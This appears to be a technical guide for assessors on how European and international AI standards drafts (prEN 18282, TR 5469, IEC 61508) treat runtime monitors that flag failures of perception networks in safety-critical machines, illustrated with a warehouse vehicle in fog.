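Another difficulty is that the draft recommends evaluation datasets that are statistically representative of real operating conditions. Such datasets are sensible for measuring accuracy, but they contain few examples of rare conditions. If one image in 10,000 shows fog, a random sample of 5,000 images will more likely than not contain no fog. A provider could therefore follow the recommendation and learn nothing about how the monitor performs in rare conditions. The draft does warn that its metrics are measurements at one point in time and do not guarantee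 stable performance in every context.

prEN 18282, the CEN-CENELEC draft that supports the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15, covers deliberate attacks. It has clauses on adversarial testing, how much the attacker is assumed to know, and acceptance criteria. The attacker's knowledge is important for a monitor because someone who knows only the network may design a printed pattern that hides a worker from it but produces a high novelty score, while someone who also knows the monitor can look for a pattern that gets past both. An assessor should ask which of these attackers the provider simulated.

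This draft defines cybersecurity in terms of malicious third parties who exploit vulnerabilities, so it can't fill the gap left by Part 5 for failures caused by fog or other bad weather. It does have a clause on detecting "model flaws", but a network that overlooks people in fog has a flaw only in the everyday sense.

Providers can use an alternative when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if they justify the choice in the technical documentation. The assessor should look for that justification before accepting a missing detector.

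### Why Europe wrote its own main texts

JTC 21 shares some work with ISO and the IEC. Its logging draft relies on FprEN ISO/IEC 24970, a shared text on AI system logging, and its computer vision draft refers to a shared standard on evaluating language processing. But the committee wrote its own texts on risk and quality management.

The main reason is that the two have different purposes. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, concerns risks to an organisation's objectives, which can include lost sales. The European risk management draft states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The two approaches can lead to different thresholds for a monitor. A company managing its own risks may let the monitor miss a few more workers to spare its customers many unnecessary stops.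 Under the product-safety approach, false alarms matter insofar as they endanger people, for instance because annoyed staff switch off the monitor.

The European quality standard has a similarly narrow aim. In its enquiry draft, quality means compliance with the AI Act, whereas in ISO 9001, the general quality standard, it also includes meeting customers' expectations. A joint text would have had to serve countries where the AI Act does not apply.

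Timing may also have been a consideration. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) shows that JTC 21 had already based its schedule on assumptions about when supporting ISO/IEC texts would be ready. Developing the main texts jointly would have made the schedule more dependent on ISO/IEC.

JTC 21 had planned to adopt ISO/IEC 24029-2, on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, as a European standard, but it may have dropped or only postponed the plan. Portail Qualité's July list of the committee's main published texts does not include such an adoption, and the computer vision draft refers to the trustworthiness framework for robustness. ETUC reported that in September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new projects without a direct link to the Commission's request, which would have delayed a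 new proposal to adopt the standard.

For an assessor, the difference is small, because adoption alone would not bring a presumption of conformity.

### General requirements and specific tests

Some researchers doubt that horizontal standards can ever be precise enough. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the AI Act, argues that robustness depends on context, so one has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it will operate. The appropriate tests also depend on the use case, the data and the model. The paper criticises the planned standards for lacking this detail, although the Commission recognised in its request that providers need a range of technical options. It proposes layered standards, in which more specific documents can add the context.

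A requirement precise enough to test may fit only one kind of product. "The detector shall find at least 99% of crouching workers in fog with 10 metres' visibility" would suit the warehouse vehicle but not a hiring tool.

Defenders of horizontal texts can point to such examples. A committee writing for every sector cannot choose one detection rate for vehicles, X-rays and job applications, because the harm from a missed input differs so much. A single figure would be too lax for some products and unattainable for others. The risk management draft likewise makes the provider set the criterion and leaves the level open.

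This defence answers the demand for numbers well, but it is weaker against the complaint about methods. The computer vision draft contains formulas, reporting rules and task-specific guidance without setting a universal pass mark, and Part 5 could do the same for monitors. It could require every provider who relies on a monitor to state the threshold, describe the unfamiliar inputs in the test set, and report detection rate, false alarm rate and coverage together. An assessor could check these for any product. Standards for machinery or medical devices could set specific limits later.

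### The timetable

The current catalogue entries from CEN-CENELEC's drafts give these dates:

| Draft | Subject | Enquiry due | Sent to enquiry | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | 15 October 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 3 March 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 12 February 2025 | 7 May 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
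| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |

The dates in the last column may be unreliable, because these drafts went to enquiry between five and fifteen months late. Slides released by the Council of the EU show that the original deadline for the whole set was April 2025, which the Commission then moved to August 2026.

To publish standards faster, CEN and CENELEC may skip the final vote on a draft if the enquiry vote is positive. CEN-CENELEC confirmed that comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. If a national body pointed out that the logging draft fails to mention rejected outputs, the published standard could still have that gap, even if everyone agreed it should be fixed. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the fast track could undermine consensus. The committee doesn't always use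 it, and EN 18286 went through a final vote.

Part 5, on robustness, has no published date, but its timing can be roughly estimated from EN 18286, which went to enquiry in October 2025 and was cited in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. At the same pace, Part 5 would have to reach enquiry by early December 2026 to be cited before Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. There is no public draft yet, so it will probably miss that date unless the committee takes the fast track. For AI in medical devices and other Annex I products, Part 5 would have to reach enquiry by around August 2027, which looks achievable.

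Assessors who want Part 5 to cover monitors can still influence it. ETUC explains that the public enquiry is open to all stakeholders in a member country, including non-members of the national standards body. The enquiry would be the best time to ask for detection rate and coverage to appear side by side, with proposed wording, since a positive vote could otherwise delay the change until the next edition.

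## Deciding how much safety depends on the monitor

Until there is a European robustness standard, assessors must decide for themselves how much evidence a monitor needs. That should depend on what the monitor does. A flag that protects a worker's life needs far more evidence than one that turns an icon amber. Clause 6 of TR 5469, available in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, sorts such cases by rating AI on two scales. The usage level reflects how directly a safety function relies on the AI, and the technology class reflects whether engineers have methods to show that the AI is safe enough.

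TR 5469 is a technical report, so it is not binding, and it presents the scheme only as "an example". An assessor therefore can't fail a product for having the wrong level. Makers would still be unwise to ignore it. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) points out that courts and other outsiders treat IEC documents, even purely informative ones, as guidance on how the profession views its own practice.

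### Usage levels

TR 5469 assigns levels to uses of AI, not to whole products, so an assessor can rate the monitor separately from the network it checks. The warehouse examples below are illustrations and do not come from TR 5469.

| Level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A learned monitor whose flag stops the vehicle |
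| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, with no automated decisions, such as diagnostics | A learned monitor that reports to a technician |
| B1 | A development tool only, for a function that can decide automatically | A learned tool that chose the threshold for the stop |
| B2 | A development tool only, for a function that cannot | A learned tool that chose when a warning light comes on |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | A monitor that slows the vehicle before a separate safety stop has to act |
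| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of sufficient separation | A monitor that only writes to a log on another computer |

The B levels are easy to overlook because the maker uses the tool only in-house. But if a learned tool picked the threshold of 5, a flaw in that tool could make the threshold too high across the whole fleet.

### Technology classes

Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, the existing standards don't work, and no known methods achieve the necessary risk reduction.

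A simple monitor can be Class I. Fog lowers an image's contrast, so engineers could write a program that flags every image with contrast below a limit they set by hand. TR 5469 explains that ordinary safety processes can assess hand-made parameters because such parameters reflect the engineers' own knowledge. It also allows some learned parameters to be treated as Class I if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. However, the contrast monitor would miss an unfamiliar freezer suit in clear air.

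The novelty monitor from the earlier example is harder to classify because its parts may belong to different classes. The libraries that calculate the score and the line of code that compares it with 5 are ordinary software, so they can be Class I. But the score depends on the network's internal representation of the image, and TR 5469 describes deep-learning models as more likely to be Class II or III. A maker who calls the whole monitor "Class I" may be describing only its code.

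### Combining the two scales

TR 5469 combines levels and classes in a table with one row per level. The rows from A1 to C follow the same pattern, so they share one row here.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C, if all learning ends before use | Existing standards | An "appropriate set of requirements" for each level | No suitable methods known at publication |
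| D, even if learning continues during use | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The Class II cells don't list any requirements. According to a footnote, readers should derive them from existing risk-reduction concepts and from the literature reviewed in later clauses. An assessor therefore has to ask the maker which requirements it chose and why they suit that level.

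The condition on learning matters for monitors that adapt. Suppose a maker designs the monitor to keep updating which images it classifies as normal, to avoid needless stops after someone repaints the warehouse floor. After a foggy week, it may classify foggy images as normal too. The table does not allow such a monitor above Level D.

### Three versions of the warehouse vehicle

Asking what would happen if a monitor stopped raising flags helps determine its level. TR 5469 doesn't use this test, but the answer usually indicates one of its levels.

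In this version, the network has missed the worker in the fog, and only the learned monitor's flag can stop the vehicle before it hits the worker. This suggests A1 for the monitor, and also for the network, because its detections stop the vehicle automatically too.

A1 is the more natural reading, because the conventional circuit that applies the brakes simply follows the monitor's flag. The maker might still argue for A2, since the monitor only diagnoses the network and the circuit does the braking. Clause 6 leaves some room for this argument because it doesn't explain what counts as "automated decision-making of the system function". The choice of level makes only a limited difference, however, because a Class III monitor has no known route at either level and a Class II monitor needs additional requirements at both, though perhaps not the same ones.

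**A learned monitor may only inform a diagnostic display**, sending its novelty score to a screen in the control room. If the monitor stops raising flags, the screen stays green and the vehicle drives as before. TR 5469 gives diagnostics as its example of level A2, so that level fits if the monitor is part of the safety-related system. If it is outside that system, C or D may fit better.

According to a note in TR 5469, the rating can also change with the role of the diagnostic function, which may be critical to functional safety or only a minor contributor. If a technician checks the screen on Fridays to find dirty cameras, the contribution is minor. If the maker's safety argument relies on a supervisor who stops the vehicle when the screen turns amber, the screen is critical. The note doesn't specify which level applies in that case. A1 doesn't fit well because a person makes the decision,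 but it would clearly be wrong to treat the monitor as a minor diagnostic.

To claim Level D, the maker needs evidence that the monitor is separated from the safety function. TR 5469 mentions sandboxes and hypervisors, which isolate programs running on the same computer. If the monitor shares a processor with the network and sometimes delays it by half a second, the monitor affects the safety function even though its results go only to a screen.

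Giving the monitor a low level also makes safety depend more on the network. In the display version, nothing besides the network stops the vehicle in the fog, so the maker has to show that the network can find the crouching worker.

**A learned monitor backed by a laser scanner.** In this version, a conventional scanner performs the safety function by measuring the distance to objects ahead and stopping the vehicle when something is too close. When an image looks unfamiliar, the monitor only slows the vehicle, so the scanner has to make fewer emergency stops. If the monitor fails, the scanner still stops the vehicle. This closely matches TR 5469's example of Level C, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. If the scanner covers every situation in which the vehicle could hit someone, the network may also drop to Level C.

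The rating holds only if the maker designed the scanner to cope without the monitor. Suppose the scanner has to stop the vehicle ten times a week without the monitor and twice a week with it. If the maker based its risk calculation on ten stops, the monitor adds safety beyond what is required, but if it used two, a failed monitor would mean five times as many stops as planned, and keeping the risk acceptable would depend on the monitor. Similarly, if the vehicle drives faster whenever the novelty score is low, the scanner has to be able to stop it from the higher speed. It also has to work in fog, which is a matter for the design check.

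Ladkin suggests a more direct approach than sorting by level. For a model that answers queries, engineers would identify which answers can contribute to a hazard and then argue that the model is accurate on those queries. For the vehicle with no scanner, the critical images are those in which the network misses a person. A detection rate calculated from hundreds of images of foggy but empty aisles provides little information about them.

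Ladkin also objects that TR 5469's basic picture of an AI system doesn't fit adaptive control, in which a neural network helps command the machine directly. NASA tested such a system on a modified F-15 aircraft in the early 2000s. In such a system, any safety function would have to sit between the controller and the parts that move the machine, so a monitor that only checked camera images would be in the wrong place. Some of the criticism may concern older wording, since Ladkin quotes a description of AI as an algorithm and a model, whereas the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes a model and its parameters.

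### What evidence each class calls for

The assessor can apply existing functional-safety standards to a Class I monitor, as to any other safety software. The contrast monitor needs a specification and must be reviewed and tested against it. The maker still has to show that low contrast is a good enough sign of the conditions in which the network fails.

A Class II monitor needs this kind of evidence where the existing standards apply, plus additional methods for the rest. TR 5469 describes how to choose these methods. It divides the making of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it and generating outputs. For each stage, the maker names the properties the system should have, works out the questions these raise, selects methods to answer them and derives acceptance criteria.

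Egawa and Mariani give verifiability as an example of a property. It raises questions such as how engineers know when verification is complete. To know this, engineers have to define which inputs the tests cover and what counts as a correct output. They can then measure performance per image or per sequence of images, and this choice can determine whether the monitor passes. Suppose the monitor misses one foggy image but flags the next a tenth of a second later. It fails on the single image but may pass on the sequence, because at 2 metres per second the vehicle has moved only 20 centimetres.

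The criteria then have to fit into an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for instance because it is as low as reasonably practicable. TR 5469 expects makers to identify and confirm the criteria during development. A criterion chosen after the results are known proves little, so an assessor could reasonably ask when the maker set each one.

For Class III, TR 5469 states that no suitable set of properties and methods was known when it was published in January 2024. It does not ban a monitor in this class, and the monitor may still perform well. The monitor might flag 99% of the foggy images in every test, but its maker would have no recognised way to use that result to claim sufficient risk reduction. An assessor could reasonably infer that the safety argument should claim no risk reduction from the monitor and that something else, such as the scanner, has to protect the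 worker.

The table is stricter than this at Level C, where it again lists no suitable methods for Class III. On a strict reading, the scanner vehicle could not have a Class III monitor even as an extra. The text doesn't settle the point, but Level C includes AI whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk, so it seems more sensible to let the maker keep the monitor without claiming any risk reduction for it.

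A monitor can also move from Class III to Class II without any change to its code, because the classes differ in which methods are available. A maker who argues that research since 2024 has supplied the missing methods must name them and show that they are sufficient for this monitor at this usage level. That is already much of the work of justifying the monitor, so the class is partly a result of the assessment as well as its starting point.

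### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) titled their conference paper on TR 5469 *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*. Unlike a technical report, the planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, can contain requirements. It started as a single document, but ISO lists that project as ended on 6 May 2024, the same day ISO/IEC registered separate projects for Part 1, on requirements, and Part 2, on guidance. Part 3 will contain application examples.

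According to DIN, Part 1 covers AI within a safety-related function, non-AI functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI that helps engineers design, develop and verify safety functions. The first two categories would cover the vehicle that relies on its monitor and the one with the scanner. TR 5469's scope doesn't mention verification, so the new wording may extend coverage to a learned program that grades the monitor's test results. Makers are to use Part 1 alongside the applicable functional-safety standards. BSI adds that Part 2 will cover in general terms how security threats can affect safety.

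None of the three parts appears to have been published by early December 2026. The latest public stage for Part 3 is the close of comments on its committee draft in April, and the catalogue entries for Parts 1 and 2 list no stage after registration. These entries may lag behind the committee's work.

Little is public about the requirements themselves. Kindermann (2025), the head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work in a mailing-list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, just before a meeting in Sydney. Kindermann noted that some people would regulate risk reduction below SIL 1, the lowest integrity level, only lightly, but suggested asking even there about requirement management, configuration management and "solid proof of validity of the concept".

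If Part 1 follows that line, makers will still have to follow basic practices even for a monitor they call a minor extra. One example is configuration management, which means keeping track of which versions belong together. If a maker retrains the network but keeps the old monitor, the novelty scores may compare new internal representations with outdated ones. But one engineer's post before a meeting is weak evidence of what the final text will require.

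### AI in the new edition of IEC 61508

The technology classes may soon become more important. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the third edition of IEC 61508-1, will replace the 2010 text. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, but the catalogue still listed the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition of IEC 61508.

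In the draft of IEC 61508 Part 1 that BSI published for comment, the standard applies to Class I software on its own and to Class II software in combination with the additional requirements in TS 22440. The scope doesn't list Class III software as covered or mention usage levels. If this wording survives, whether a maker can claim conformity with IEC 61508 will depend partly on the monitor's class. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, makers of Class II monitors will have to meet additional requirements that haven't been published.

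A note in the same draft allows makers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs software of any class. A maker could therefore truthfully advertise SIL 2 hardware running a Class III monitor, even though the SIL rating would apply only to the hardware and not to the monitor's ability to recognise fog.

The draft of Part 3, which deals with software, is less clear. The scope clause in BSI's version says the standard applies to Class I, then names Classes II and III after a semicolon, so they may or may not be included. IEC's list of changes confirms that the final version of Part 1 clarifies the treatment of AI by technology class, but it doesn't give the wording. Until the new edition is published, an assessor should treat a claim of conformity with its AI provisions as a claim about a draft.

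## Checking the monitor's design, independence and fallback

Once an assessor knows how much safety depends on the monitor, they can check whether its design could work. Clause 10.2 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, describes the main designs and their weaknesses, so an assessor can use it as a plan for a design review. The clause is based on the principle that a system able to tolerate a failure of its AI is preferable to one whose maker has only improved the AI.

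### Monitors that check the input

An input monitor computes some properties of the camera image and raises a flag if they differ too much from those of the training images.

The simplest input monitors set separate limits for each property. Suppose the training images range in brightness from 40 to 200 and in contrast from 10 to 80. A torch in an unlit aisle produces an image with a brightness of 50 and a contrast of 75. Both values are within the limits, but no training image was both that dark and that high in contrast. According to TR 5469, simple limits are unlikely to find such gaps, particularly in data with many dimensions. A camera image has at least one dimension per pixel. Anomaly detectors can learn which combinations are normal, but the maker has to choose one that suits the data.

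Whether inputs are normal also depends on how they change over time. If a camera freezes, it keeps sending the same ordinary picture of an empty aisle while the vehicle moves, and a monitor that checks each image separately will accept every one.

Simple limits can still work well on fog. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, using a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their monitor measured brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edges, and rejected any image with an extreme value. In the heaviest artificial fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images and the monitor caught 96% of those errors. But it rejected most of the images that the network had read correctly, so the system gave an output on only about 5% of them. These four measurements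 would hardly change for an unfamiliar freezer suit in clear air, because the suit affects only a small part of the image, while fog affects all of it.

A maker can also check the conditions of use with other sensors. In the landing experiment, a separate monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with fixed ranges. Engineers can verify and certify simple rules like these. In the warehouse, a humidity sensor could trigger a lower speed regardless of what the camera shows, but it would not detect a dirty lens.

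### Monitors that check the output

An output monitor compares the network's results with a limit or with another model's prediction. It can therefore catch errors even on familiar images, provided the result looks wrong. A fixed limit might rule out a person four metres tall. An adaptive limit depends on earlier results. For example, a person detected six metres ahead cannot be gone from the next image a tenth of a second later.

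*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a rule-based monitor of this kind for a driving system. In 100 difficult simulated runs, the perception network failed its safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of them. It raised no false alarms in normal driving. The paper attributes the two misses to "a specification gap, not a monitor failure". An assessor should not accept that distinction, because the rules are part of the monitor and a pedestrian is in the same danger either way.

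The fog example shows a larger gap. A rule that checks for disappearing people can't catch the error if the network never detects the worker, because there is no track to lose and an empty aisle is a plausible result.

Where conventional rules cannot describe normal outputs, TR 5469 mentions training a smaller network on the main model's outputs and labelled data to predict how trustworthy each output is. Such a monitor learns from the errors the main model makes on the maker's data, so if those data contain no fog, it cannot learn from them what errors in fog look like.

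### Monitors that read the network's internals

The novelty monitor in the warehouse belongs to this group, because it measures distances within the network's internal representation. Dario and colleagues built a different version. They collected values from one of the network's last layers for correct detections, sorted them into groups and drew a boundary, called a box, around each group. During use, the monitor flags any detection whose values fall outside every box.

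They argue that nobody should call this OOD monitoring, because an unusual internal pattern can come from an unfamiliar image or from a familiar image that the network processes incorrectly. A maker who advertises "OOD detection" based on internal values should therefore show results for both cases.

These monitors fail when the network discards the information they need. The foggy image scored 9 in the example because the network's internal values for it were unusual. Another network might give it almost the same values as an image of an empty aisle, and the novelty score would then be an ordinary 2. A monitor that checks each detected object also needs a rule for images in which the network detects nothing.

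### Measures of uncertainty

Some monitors measure uncertainty instead of novelty. TR 5469 treats Bayesian networks as an explicit measure of uncertainty, and dropout, ensembles and softmax scores as approximations.

| Method | What it computes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | A range of results, from a probability distribution over the network's weights | The range depends on assumptions about the weights |
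| Dropout | The spread of results over several runs, with random parts of the network switched off | All runs share one set of training data, and repeated runs take time |
| Ensemble | The disagreement among several separately trained networks | The networks may agree on the same mistake |
| Softmax score | The final layer's values, converted into shares that add up to 1 | One share can be close to 1 for an image that fits no category |
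| Uncertainty wrapper | A bound on the error rate in similar situations, based on earlier tests | The bound says little about situations missing from those tests |

TR 5469 warns that confidence scores need careful calibration before they can be read as probabilities, and that classifiers often give "incorrect but confident outputs". It adds that this overconfidence occurs after small changes to ordinary inputs as well as on extreme ones. Calibration does not necessarily carry over to new conditions. A maker might calibrate a network on dry aisles so that it is right 90% of the time when its score is 0.9. In fog, it may be right 60% of the time at the same score, so the score would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

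An uncertainty wrapper estimates the uncertainty of a model's output from outside the model. TR 5469 mentions wrappers in one sentence, as an aid to automated decisions or to a person deciding whether to accept the AI's proposal. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains how they work. One component estimates whether the input is outside the intended scope. Another uses a decision tree to group inputs by factors that affect quality, which for the warehouse might be lighting and distance. Engineers then measure the error rate in each group on representative data not used to build the tree. The wrapper combines the results from both components into an upper bound on the likelihood of error, at a stated confidence level.

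If the network is wrong on 2 of 100 images in the group "dim aisle, over 10 metres", the observed error rate is 2%, but the upper bound at 99% confidence is about 8%. With 20 errors in 1,000 images, the bound falls to about 3.3%. So a wrapper gives a higher uncertainty estimate where the maker has tested less, which is an advantage over a softmax score.

The maker still chooses the factors. If fog is not among them, the wrapper may assign a foggy image to a group calibrated in clear air. Because the tree has sharp boundaries, the estimate can also jump when a person moves from 9.9 to 10.1 metres away. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) measures overconfidence separately from excessive caution. An assessor should ask for separate measurements too, because overconfidence lets a vehicle drive on when it should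 stop.

Wrappers may be better suited to systems that advise people than to machines that must act within a second. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied one to flow cytometry, a technique for analysing cells, so that users could decide how much to rely on each result.

### Four questions for the maker

TR 5469 lists four points to consider when developing a monitor. Each converts easily into a question.

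| Point in TR 5469 | Question for the maker | An answer that should prompt further questions |
|---|---|---|
| Types of fault detected | Which failures of the network does the monitor flag, and which does it miss? | "All unreliable outputs" |
| How faults show themselves at runtime | What can the monitor measure when each failure occurs? | "Low confidence", although an empty aisle scores low as well |
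| Performance benchmarks of different monitors | Which other monitors did you test on the same data? | Results for the chosen monitor only |
| Types of intervention | What happens after a flag, and what new danger could that cause? | "The system enters a safe state", with no description of that state |

The list omits an important question from the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), which is how to derive a monitor's requirements from the safety objectives. A maker could answer the other four questions well and still not know how many missed flags would be too many.

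### Flagging in time to stop

The most common response to a flag is to switch to a backup. TR 5469 points out that the monitor must detect a problem while a moving machine can still reach its safe state. Otherwise, inertia can carry the machine into danger even after the backup has taken over.

The stopping distance is v × t + v² ÷ (2a), where v is the speed, t the time from image to braking and a the deceleration. Suppose the warehouse vehicle travels at 2 metres per second. The monitor takes 0.5 seconds to raise a flag, the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to engage, and a loaded vehicle slows by 1 metre per second every second. The vehicle travels 1.4 metres before braking and 2 metres while braking, so it needs 3.4 metres to stop. If the worker in the fog is 4 metres away when the camera takes the picture, the vehicle stops 60 centimetres short of the worker.

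Suppose customers complain about false alarms, and the maker changes the monitor so that it needs five unusual images in a row before it raises its flag. At ten images a second, this adds 0.4 seconds, during which the vehicle travels another 80 centimetres. The stopping distance becomes 4.2 metres, and the vehicle hits the worker even though the monitor correctly raised its flag. A detection rate calculated image by image would not reveal the problem.

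Moisture can also make the floor slippery, so the condition that makes the flag necessary can weaken the fallback too. If the slippery floor halves the deceleration, braking alone takes 4 metres and the total stopping distance rises to 5.4 metres, even with the original monitor. The maker could limit the speed near the cold store to 1.6 metres per second, which would shorten the stopping distance on the slippery floor to about 3.7 metres.

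*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls the interval between an alarm and a specified failure "lead time". In the first version of the example, the vehicle would reach the worker 1.5 seconds after the flag if it kept its speed, and it needs at least 1.2 seconds of warning. An assessor should ask for both figures, and for the longest delay as well as the average. Annex A of TR 5469 supports this request because it describes guaranteed maximum cycle and response times as applicable to AI elements too.

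The overall risk calculation should include the monitor's delay. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes earlier work by Kaczmarek that bounds the risk of failure using the monitor's miss rate, false alarm rate and distribution of delays. But that bound assumes random errors and would not hold against an attacker who tampers with the monitor's inputs.

### Slowing down before stopping

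Table A.2 in TR 5469 comments on the use of IEC 61508-3's software architecture techniques with AI. One is graceful degradation, which means keeping a reduced service running instead of failing completely. TR 5469 applies it "in case of a lowered certainty of an output value". This is the closest the report comes to describing a reject option.

The warehouse vehicle could drive normally up to a novelty score of 4, slow to 0.8 metres per second between 4 and 5, and stop above 5. At the lower speed it needs only about 90 centimetres to stop on a dry floor. Staff might find occasional slowing easier to tolerate than frequent stops.

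The entry gives a maker very little guidance. It does not specify a level of certainty or how often the system may degrade. It also refers to the certainty of the output, which may not change when the input is unfamiliar, so, read literally, the entry does not cover the novelty score. The annex mainly concerns Class I elements, and a learned monitor is likely to be in a higher class. An assessor can cite the entry to show that degradation is a recognised technique, but cannot use it to demand a threshold.

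### Confining the model to a safe envelope

A maker can also limit what the model can command, without having to determine whether the model is uncertain. TR 5469 describes a conventional supervisor that calculates a range of acceptable outputs, called the safe envelope, and cuts off anything outside it. For example, if a learned driving controller commands 2 metres per second where the supervisor's limit is 0.8, the vehicle drives at 0.8.

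TR 5469 warns that simple limits can defeat the purpose of using AI. If the supervisor always capped speed at 0.3 metres per second, the vehicle would stay that slow whatever the controller had learned. Fixed limits also tend to work poorly for moving machines, because a machine's state does not respond immediately to a new command.

Control engineers handle this with barrier functions. For the vehicle, a simple barrier function is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the stopping distance. While this value is positive, the vehicle can still stop in time. The supervisor either keeps it from reaching zero or uses it to trigger a switch to a conventional controller. TR 5469 notes that such envelopes are typically conservative, so they reduce performance somewhat.

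Confining the machine to a safe envelope protects against bad driving decisions, but it protects against bad perception only if the supervisor has a source of information about the surroundings other than the perception network. If the network that missed the worker also supplies the distance to the nearest obstacle, the supervisor will calculate an envelope that is safe only if the aisle is empty.

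*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tried to deal with this by correcting the perception results during driving. With perfect perception, all 54 simulated scenarios ended safely. With the uncorrected learned perception module, 45 ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. The correction prevented 33 of these failures. In the other 12, the module's errors were larger than the data used to design the correction had suggested, so the safety proof did not apply. A maker who presents a mathematical guarantee should be able to show how often its assumptions hold in real use.

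### What independence means

TR 5469 allows a monitor to be a learned model, but then justifies the design by the monitor's level of independence from the main system. Table A.2 accepts monitors on the same computer or a separate one. It suggests a conventional program or an AI with different training or a different algorithm, and also lists diversity of training data and hardware for consideration. Clause 10.2 adds different teams, sensors, problem formulations and labelling rules.

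Labelling rules are easy to overlook when checking independence. Two teams might train different networks on images labelled by the same contractor, whose staff do not mark people who are more than half hidden. Both networks would then learn to ignore a worker crouching behind a pallet, even though they share no code.

Using different sensors does not guarantee independence either. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to structured safety arguments, includes among the objections a monitor design has to answer that sensors may have difficulty in the same situations. Fog, for example, degrades a camera image and scatters a laser scanner's light, so a maker who cites the scanner as independent should test both in the same fog.

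The warehouse vehicle example in TR 5469 shows how easily designers can take independence for granted. A neural network turns camera images into a depth image, and conventional software checks the depth image and triggers the protective stop. TR 5469 simply assumes that the safety functions are independent of each other. It also raises the question of what happens if the vehicle's surroundings differ from the training environment, but describes no monitor that would detect the difference.

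For redundant networks, the report suggests an analytical argument that common-cause failures are absent, backed by testing and simulation. Simulation can only reveal causes that someone thought to include. If no scenario contains frost on the lens, for example, the results can't show whether frost would make the networks fail together, so an assessor should ask for the list of simulated causes before looking at the results.

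Separate development reduces shared failures but does not eliminate them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a single version failed 387 times, and a group of three deciding by majority vote failed 131 times. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure. Many shared failures occurred where the specification was hard or ambiguous. The study tested ordinary programs rather than image networks, but an unclear definition of "person" could likewise cause a network and its monitor to fail on the same inputs.

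"Independent" can also describe either the software of two components or their failures. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proposes a driving system in which a safety layer can override a learned obstacle detector. The safety layer may also use learned lane information to work out whether an obstacle is in the vehicle's path, and the proof of safety holds if the obstacle and lane outputs don't depend on each other. But the obstacle and lane detectors use the same sensor data, so their software can meet this condition even when dirt on a shared camera spoils both outputs. An assessor should check which kind of independence a safety argument claims.

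### Do monitors fail where their models fail?

Recent experiments suggest that monitors based on a model's own internals often miss the model's failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, studied a detector that finds people in photographs. Without a monitor, it found 64.3% of them. The researchers then added three established OOD methods that read the detector's internal features, set each to a false alarm rate of 5%, and counted only the images that the monitor accepted. The detector found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in those images, so the monitors had rejected hardly any of the images in which it missed people. The photographs were of familiar kinds, and the missed people did little to make the detector's features look unusual.

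The researchers' own monitor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a separate general-purpose vision model. With this monitor, the detector found 84.5% of the people in accepted images. Part of the gain probably comes from training the monitor on labelled examples of the detector's failures, which the three OOD methods did not use. But with a monitor trained on the same labels using DINO's features alone, the detector found only 69.1%.

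An assessor who wanted the monitor to be completely separate from the detector would prefer the DINO-only monitor. The monitor that also reads the detector's internals works far better, but it therefore shares some of the detector's weaknesses. It helped less in rain, snow and fog, where the detector found 71.4% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, against 66.1% without a monitor. It also has to run a second large model, and running it on only some of the images to save time would delay the flag.

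Results from the runway experiment were more mixed. On ordinary test images, the monitor that read the network's internals caught about a fifth of the errors. It caught a similar or larger share under fog, blur and excess brightness. Under the strongest artificial noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and this monitor caught only 6% of the errors. The simple image-property monitor caught all of them, but only because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues recommend running the image-property monitor first, then using the internal monitor on the images it accepts.

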